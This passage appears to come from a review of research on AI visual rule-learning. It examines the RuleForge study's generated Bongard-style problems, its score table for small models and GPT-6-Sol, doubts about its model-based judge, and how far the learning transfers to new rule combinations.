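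People predicted the labels correctly only 53.9% of the time. One AI player was right 80.7% of the time but won just 15.7% of its games. Players predict the labels of scenes they have built themselves, and a scene is most informative when its label is hard to predict, so high accuracy can mean that a player keeps building scenes it learns nothing from. The vision-language models' scenes were less informative than random ones by the researchers' measure.

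### RuleForge and its generated problems

None of these methods changes the model's weights, but Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *RuleForge*, trained four small models, each with 1.5 to 4 billion weights, on Bongard-Forge100k, a new collection of generated problems. The collection starts from 62 basic rules about properties such as number, containment, symmetry and alignment. Each rule has one program that generates scenes and another that checks whether a scene obeys the rule.

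Some problems combine two basic rules, for example one about number and one about position. The positive examples satisfy both rules, while close negative examples satisfy one and break the other, so neither rule alone separates the positive examples from the negative ones. The generator also rejects a problem if a simple statistic on the designers' list, such as the number of objects, would separate them.

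The collection has 108,797 problems. The models trained on 86,000 of them, and the test used another 19,297 with familiar rules and 3,500 with 24 new combinations of rules. The models first learned to choose and state rules, and then also learned to write programs that draw scenes for a given rule. In the final stage, they wrote six programs at a time, and training favoured the programs whose scenes obeyed the rule most reliably.

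For comparison, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-6-Sol without any training on the task. OpenAI released this mid-priced model in September 2026, and it is less capable than the flagship GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, with the small models' scores before and after training.

| Model | Familiar rules, chosen | Familiar rules, stated | New combinations, chosen | New combinations, stated |
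|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniLIP-3B | 64.1 → 85.0 | 4.8 → 24.6 | 37.6 → 66.0 | 0.2 → 16.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.3 → 87.3 | 17.6 → 38.3 | 62.5 → 58.7 | 0.7 → 1.7 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 33.3 → 80.0 | 3.8 → 20.0 | 35.0 → 67.1 | 1.0 → 1.6 |
| Show-o2-1.5B | 25.0 → 81.7 | 3.0 → 22.6 | 25.0 → 42.3 | 6.7 → 1.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol, untrained | 68.8 | 21.3 | 84.1 | 5.3 |

### Why did GPT-6-Sol choose so many rules and state so few?

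GPT-6-Sol chose the right rule from a list for 84.09% of the new combinations but stated it for only 5.31%. Xu and colleagues conclude that picking a rule from a list doesn't mean a model could have found it alone. This is surely right, and earlier tests of o1 and InternVL2.5 showed much the same. The size of the difference is harder to interpret.

Choosing correctly was probably easier for combinations than for single rules. The test seems to offer four options, and a solver can eliminate an option with two conditions if either one fails. This would explain why GPT-6-Sol chose correctly more often for the combinations than for the "familiar" rules, which were no more familiar to it than the combinations.

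Stating a combination, however, requires stating both parts. This is fair, because one part alone doesn't separate the two sides, but it lowers the score sharply. If the familiar test is like the training set, about nine in ten of its problems use a single basic rule. GPT-6-Sol stated 21.3% of the familiar rules. If it had the same chance of finding each part of a combination, independently of the other, it would find both 4.5% of the time. It stated 5.3% of the combinations, which is close to that estimate and gives no sign that it has special difficulty combining rules. Its low score on familiar rules is more puzzling.

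The marking may have contributed to GPT-6-Sol's low score. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, judged each answer by comparing it with the official rule, and its judgments matched people's on 94% of 400 answers. But when about 95% of answers are wrong, a judge that rejects everything also matches people about 95% of the time, so overall agreement is weak evidence of how often the judge rejects correct answers. If all of the 6% disagreement came from correct answers that the judge rejected, GPT-6-Sol's true score would be about 11%, which is double its measured score but still far below 84%. The judge might also do worse on GPT-6-Sol's answers than on those of the trained models, which had learned the wording of the official rules.

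Some of the rejected answers may also have been valid rules. The generator excludes only the simple alternatives on its designers' list, and a capable model may find others that separate the twelve scenes. The judge checked whether an answer meant the same as the official rule, so it would mark these wrong. Xu and colleagues have an exact description of every scene, so they could test a stated rule by writing it as a program and running it on the twelve scenes, but they report no such test for GPT-6-Sol.

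When GPT-6-Sol was given the rule and instructions for the drawing commands, 22 of its 24 programs for the new combinations ran, and about 91% of the scenes they drew were correct. It could therefore apply many of the combinations, and its main difficulty was finding the official rule in the pictures or wording it in a way that the judge accepted.

Nobody tested people on these problems, so GPT-6-Sol's score isn't evidence of a gap between people and machines. The researchers checked 1,000 of the problems by hand and corrected 34 that had an ambiguous or invalid option, but that check didn't measure how many a person could solve without the answer. People might state far more than 5% of the combinations, or they might find many of them very hard, as Foundalis's students did with several of Bongard's puzzles.

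### Human-like learning or familiarity with one generator?

After training, all four small models chose the familiar rules much more often than GPT-6-Sol did. Three of them also improved by 17 to 32 points at choosing new combinations, while Qwen3-VL got slightly worse. The three that improved had learned more than a fixed list of complete rules, but the new combinations reuse basic rules from training, and the same generator draws the scenes.

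The results for stating the new combinations were less encouraging. Only UniLIP improved substantially, to 16.5%, and Show-o2 fell from 6.7% to 1.4%. UniLIP may also have learned to state only a few combinations. The 3,500 problems use just 24, so if each appeared equally often, a model that always stated four correctly and never the other 20 would score about 17%. Each model was trained only once, so it is unknown how much these scores would change in a second run.

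Another of Xu and colleagues' experiments suggests that the models often couldn't use what they had learned. A trained model had to state the rule of a problem and then write a program to generate some scenes that obey it and some that break it. The score is the share of scenes that are correct, so a program whose scenes all break the rule still gets 50%. For the new combinations, only 42.6% of the programs ran. The rest scored zero, and the overall score was 21.2%. The programs that ran therefore averaged 21.2/42.6, or about 50%, which is no better than ignoring the rule. When the models were given the correct rule, the programs that ran averaged 63%.

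Other studies of training on generated puzzles also found uneven transfer. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) trained models on jigsaws and two other kinds of picture puzzle. Training on one kind improved performance only on that kind, while training on a mix improved performance on all three. In *TurtleAI* (2026), models trained to write drawing programs got better at the benchmark's DSReal tasks. On hand-drawn tasks, the weaker models improved noticeably, but Qwen2-VL-72B, a stronger model, hardly improved.

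On this evidence, networks trained on many generated problems mostly become familiar with the generator's rules and pictures, and gain some ability to recognize new combinations of those rules. People bring knowledge from outside the test to Bongard's puzzles, and each puzzle may depend on a property that no other puzzle uses. Xu and colleagues could test their models on Bongard's hundred puzzles to check whether they learned anything as general as what people bring, but they report scores only for their own collection.
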